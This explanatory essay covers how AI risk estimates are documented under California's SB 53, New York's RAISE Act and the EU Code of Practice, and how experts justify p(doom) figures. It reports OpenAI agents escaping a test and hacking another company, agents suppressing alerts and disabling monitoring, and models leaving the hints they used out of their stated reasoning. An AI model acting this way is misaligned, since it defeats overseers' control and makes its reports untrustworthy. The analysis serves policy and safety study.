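No law requires independent experts to keep a record of the evidence behind their estimates of AI risk. California and the European Union require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to write about catastrophic risks, and New York soon will too, but none of these rules requires the companies to give the risk as a percentage.

### What developers must write

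California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, when it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved.

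Some of the most sensitive risks arise before a model's release, when the developer's own staff are using it. California's SB 53 requires the developer to send a summary of any assessment of those risks to the state's emergency services office every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

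New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so as of December 2026 no developer has had to comply. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*) requires a developer to describe its methods "in detail", which California does not, and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

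The European rules go furthest. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drew up. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way.

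For each model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that resembles the table behind "10% by 2100". The signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also attach all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection makes it harder for the signatory to show officials only reassuring samples.

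| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force and enforceable |
| Public documents | Framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Documents for officials only | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full framework and model reports |
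| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | The same | In reports to the AI Office, only what national security law requires |
| Estimate of the risk | Summary of assessments and results | The same | Probability and severity, in numbers or words |

California and New York let developers redact much of what they publish, but a developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report explaining exactly how a model helped testers design a pathogen would also help people who want to do harm. But outside experts with no stake in the company see the least of the risk calculation, though they are the people who most need to redo it.

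### Why "low" is enough

The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a probability. Signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm", but they may express the estimate as a score, a range of figures or a word such as "moderate" or "critical". SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a summary of the developer's assessments but do not specify what form an assessment should take.

A developer has good reason to describe risk in words rather than numbers. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer publishes an estimate of 0.5% and an accident follows, it may have to explain why that number was reasonable. The word "low" is harder to challenge because critics must first establish what it meant.

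Risks that are low for each model can also add up to one that few people would call low. Suppose developers release 20 models, each with an independent 0.5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. Every developer could honestly describe its own risk as low, and none of these rules requires anyone to calculate the total.

Even if developers published percentages, they wouldn't be comparable with a p(doom), because they would refer to different events. Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. A developer could, without contradicting itself, give a 10% chance of the first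 and a one-in-a-million chance of the second.

The code does require signatories to document one kind of forecast, though it concerns capabilities rather than deaths. Signatories must sort models into tiers by how dangerous their capabilities are and estimate when they will first have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain their justifications, assumptions and uncertainties. Many of these forecasts should prove right or wrong within a few years, so the AI Office could score signatories on their accuracy as well as their paperwork. Accuracy is much harder to score for a probability of catastrophe.

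### What developers' reports have looked like

Documents from 2025 show the usual style of these records, though they predate SB 53 taking effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it switched on stricter ASL-3 safeguards against people who might use the model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but said it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI made a similar choice that August in its system card for GPT-5, the report it published alongside the model. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

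In both cases, written rules changed how a company classified and protected a model. The companies had written those rules themselves, and Anthropic acted before California passed SB 53 and before the EU's duties began. So these cases show that a written threshold can affect a company that takes it seriously, but not that a legal duty would have the same effect on one that doesn't.

Neither classification is a probability of harm, because a capability threshold concerns only what a model could help someone do. The risk also depends on who wants to do it, how often they try and whether anyone stops them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) makes this criticism of the leading companies' frameworks in general.

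Anthropic came closer to an estimate in its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage. It judged the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible, and supported this with a long written argument. A separate team within Anthropic reviewed the report, as did METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and METR broadly agreed with the conclusion. The written argument is much better than a bare label for readers who want to check the reasoning. But one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in a million, and they would probably want different safeguards.

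From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer followed the required procedures, but does not have to judge whether its models are safe. A developer could follow the procedures and still miss a serious danger, as the Nimrod's safety case missed a fire hazard.

### When a disclosure becomes evidence

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from an isolated test and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. News reports describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, not a breach of SB 53.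 No court has yet ruled on these claims.

California's complaint against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own publications. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an early October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at any AI company might now advise disclosing less in such reports.

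But the same lawsuit also faults OpenAI for saying too little. Bonta blames the company's "lack of transparency" for the public's ignorance of the full risk. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

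The outcome will probably influence what developers write more than any checklist does. Developers will learn to write defensively if courts treat candid reports mainly as confessions, but candour will be the safer choice if the heaviest penalties go to companies that hid what they knew. To encourage candour, the Code of Practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that statement doesn't bind a Californian court.

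SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion could fall outside that definition. OpenAI has since called for a broader law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

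A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" compared with an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The state may now want stricter regulation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that two days after the lawsuit, the state recommended safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

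### Does the person who signs understand the argument?

Someone at an AI company has to read the safety case for a model and decide whether to release it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) warns that this person may not understand what they are approving. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. Now companies are in a hurry, and an AI model can produce a coherent document that no human has thought through.

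They propose that the decision-maker sign and justify a statement that her understanding is sufficient for the decision. She would have to show that she understands the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why she framed the decision as she did. For each of these four, she would demonstrate that she can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, which makes twenty demonstrations for one decision.

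Two parts of the proposal address problems that ordinary records tend to hide. The decision-maker must list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. She can also record "felt unease", which Barrett and colleagues treat as a clue to flaws in the argument that nobody has yet identified. An engineer who distrusts a safeguard but can't say why would have somewhere to write that down, and others would have a reason to investigate.

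Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. One was a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products and had to consider whether the agent might secretly work against it. The other was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Working through the cases led the researchers to change the safety argument and the design of the fictional system, which suggests that the exercise involves real thinking. They devised the tests of understanding but had nobody take them, so the study doesn't show how well real decision-makers understand what they sign, or whether the tests would identify those who don't.

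The proposal would also mean a lot of extra work for people who are already short of time. Unless someone conducts the tests in person, a hurried executive could have an AI model write her statement as well.

### Independent experts, from a number to an argument

A bare p(doom) comes with almost no record, and often without a stated event or deadline. A survey answer is a little better documented, because the organisers fix the question and the date, but readers usually don't learn why any one person gave their answer.

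In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and successful general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. AI as Normal Technology summarises the results. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants wrote extensive rationales, so readers can see what scenarios they had in mind. In one, an AI cools the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. The rationales contained few quantitative models, and few participants changed their minds.

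In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps. He argued for each step at length and gave it a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
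| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems with safe goals is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. A reader who disagrees with one step can replace that figure and keep the rest. If he thinks safe systems are no harder to build than unsafe ones, he can lower the figure for that step from 40% to 10%, and the total falls to 1.3%.

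In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had supported the original estimate with one of the fullest arguments published on the subject, but the one-sentence note he added to the abstract did not say which steps had changed. The original table narrows down the possibilities. Even if he had become certain that such systems would be feasible by 2070, the total would have risen only to 7.9%, so he must have raised at least one other probability. Doubling either of the 40% figures would have been enough.

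Dated, specific records are worth having because they let readers question an expert's estimate when new evidence appears. The expert behind "10% by 2100" wrote on 1 October 2026 that she would move to 15% if models disabled their monitoring in ordinary use. Days later, OpenAI made the disclosure that California now cites. Her readers could ask whether agents deployed inside a company count as ordinary use, and she would have to answer or explain why her number had not moved.

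### Can too many steps bias the answer?

Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make the result too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving probabilities near 100%, so every extra step lowers the product. They also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the next one. If strategic AI systems exist, everyone is racing to build more of them and some have already done $1 trillion in damage, the next step may be much more likely than it looks from today. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same catastrophe.

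Small errors matter if they all run in the same direction. If six figures are multiplied together and each is 10% too low, the result is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 times the correct value.

The objection does not show that Carlsmith's 5% was too low, since an author can also overestimate every step, and a direct estimate of the total may be based on mood. It is a good reason to estimate the total both directly and by multiplying the steps. If an expert says 20% when asked directly but gets 5% by multiplying, she should look for a step she has underrated or a route she has missed, or else admit that her direct answer was too high.

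A detailed record can make catastrophe look more or less likely, depending on whether its author set out to argue for danger or for safety. Each uncertain step added to an argument lowers the probability that all the steps hold. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent claims, and its author is 99% sure of each. She can be only about 90% sure (0.99¹⁰) that all ten are true, so a longer list of claims makes the system look more dangerous. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in a safety case requires extremely high confidence in every part, and that simple ways of combining the parts often assume they are independent when they are not.

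### Modelling the route to harm

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, use a method closer to how engineers assess nuclear plants. They choose a specific scenario and model how often someone attempts it, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage follows. After estimating the risk without AI, they estimate how AI changes each part. They use test results, such as a model's score on a set of hacking problems, as evidence for the size of the change.

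To illustrate the calculation, suppose 50 criminal groups attack hospitals' computers. In each attack, the group must break in, avoid detection and lock the files.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of avoiding detection | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
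| Expected damage each year | $40 million | $160 million |

A reader who accepts that AI helps criminals break in but doubts that they will attack more often can change the number of attempts back to 4 and get a result of $80 million. A hospital can see that better detection would reduce the damage whoever is right.

In the full method, experts give a most likely value and a range for every entry. They follow a structured procedure similar to the Delphi method and can revise their answers. A computer then draws random values from the ranges thousands of times and counts how often the damage exceeds, say, $100 million. The result is a statement such as "a 30% chance of more than $100 million in damage a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit. US aviation rules already set this kind of limit, allowing certain catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours.

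Murray and colleagues acknowledge that high confidence is hard to reach through many steps, and that this problem partly applies to their own method. They believe that ranges and random draws let them make confident claims anyway. The draws carry the experts' stated uncertainty through to the answer, but they can't correct ranges that are all too low for the same reason, so the objection still applies.

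The method is most convincing for cyberattacks, where its developers have tested it most and criminals regularly provide new cases. The developers also intend it to cover loss of control over AI, where nobody can count past attempts and the most important entries would again be the judgments of people who have never seen the event. They say there is too little data on harm from AI to test such models properly. A model is still more useful than a single total if it shows which entries are guesses.

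### Does a probability need a justification?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for AI as Normal Technology, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities, partly because forecasters can't justify them to a sceptic. A forecaster could do so by counting similar past events or by reasoning from a reliable theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no accepted theory, so forecasters must rely on their own judgment. Their track records can't show that this judgment is reliable, since ordinary forecasting questions barely test skill at judging very unlikely events.

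They support the last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the first forecaster scoring better.

The other part of the argument is about legitimacy, and holds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people could not simply reject. Saying "the experts said 10%" would not be enough to justify stopping a company from releasing an AI model openly.

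Forecasters who defend these numbers reply that everyone makes estimates. A critic who calls the risk negligible has also made a forecast, but in a word that readers will interpret differently. A change in an estimate can also warn people, even if its level is unreliable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. However, that question had a near deadline and plenty of relevant news, so we can learn little from the forecast's success about forecasts of extinction.

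A better argument for numerical estimates is that they show what people disagree about. Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. A worried expert gives 10% and 80%. If the attack happens, the sceptic learns far more than the expert, who expected it. The numbers also limit how much each can raise their estimate of catastrophe. The chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe can't exceed the chance of a catastrophe, so after the attack the sceptic's estimate can be at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in ten thousand, and the expert's at most 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 12.5%. If the sceptic then puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred, at least one of her earlier numbers was wrong, and she should say which.

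I find Narayanan and Kapoor persuasive on the legitimacy of risk estimates but less so on their usefulness. A government should not restrict people because of a number nobody can explain. But it also has to decide how much to spend on testing models or preparing for attacks, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. An evidence record would only partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because writing down a guess doesn't turn it into a measurement. It would let officials see how much of the estimate is a guess, much as they did when they read the tournament's rationales.

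### When a machine writes the reasons

With a language model, producing a well-written rationale now takes almost no effort. An expert can settle on an estimate of 10%, ask a model for a page of supporting reasons with sources, and sign the result. This could lead more experts to publish estimates they would otherwise withhold because documenting them takes too long. But the model has no access to the expert's actual reasons, so it can only supply reasons that might lead someone to say 10%.

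A polished record also becomes weaker evidence of care. Suppose half of all experts are careful, and that before AI models, 80% of careful experts and 20% of careless ones wrote full records. A reader who saw a full record could be 80% sure that its author was careful. If models raise those shares to 95% and 90%, the reader can be only 51% sure, barely above the 50% he would assume without a record.

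Some researchers let models make the estimates. Murray and colleagues explore this because few people know both AI and fields such as biological weapons, and they intend to check the models' answers against those of human experts first. That check is possible for a criminal's chance of breaking into a network, but for the chance of extinction it would show only that the models agree with people. Kauk's survey of 241 models suggests they may agree because they repeat what people have written.

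A model's stated reasons can also be as unreliable as those of the shoppers who chose stockings by position. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. An evidence record copied from such reasoning could be clear and detailed but still misstate why the model chose its number.

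The experiment worked because the researchers had planted the hints and knew what to look for. A reviewer of an expert's record doesn't have that advantage, but he can ask her what her estimate would be without the laboratory test, or which of her sources she trusts least. If she did the thinking herself, she should be able to answer without rereading the record.
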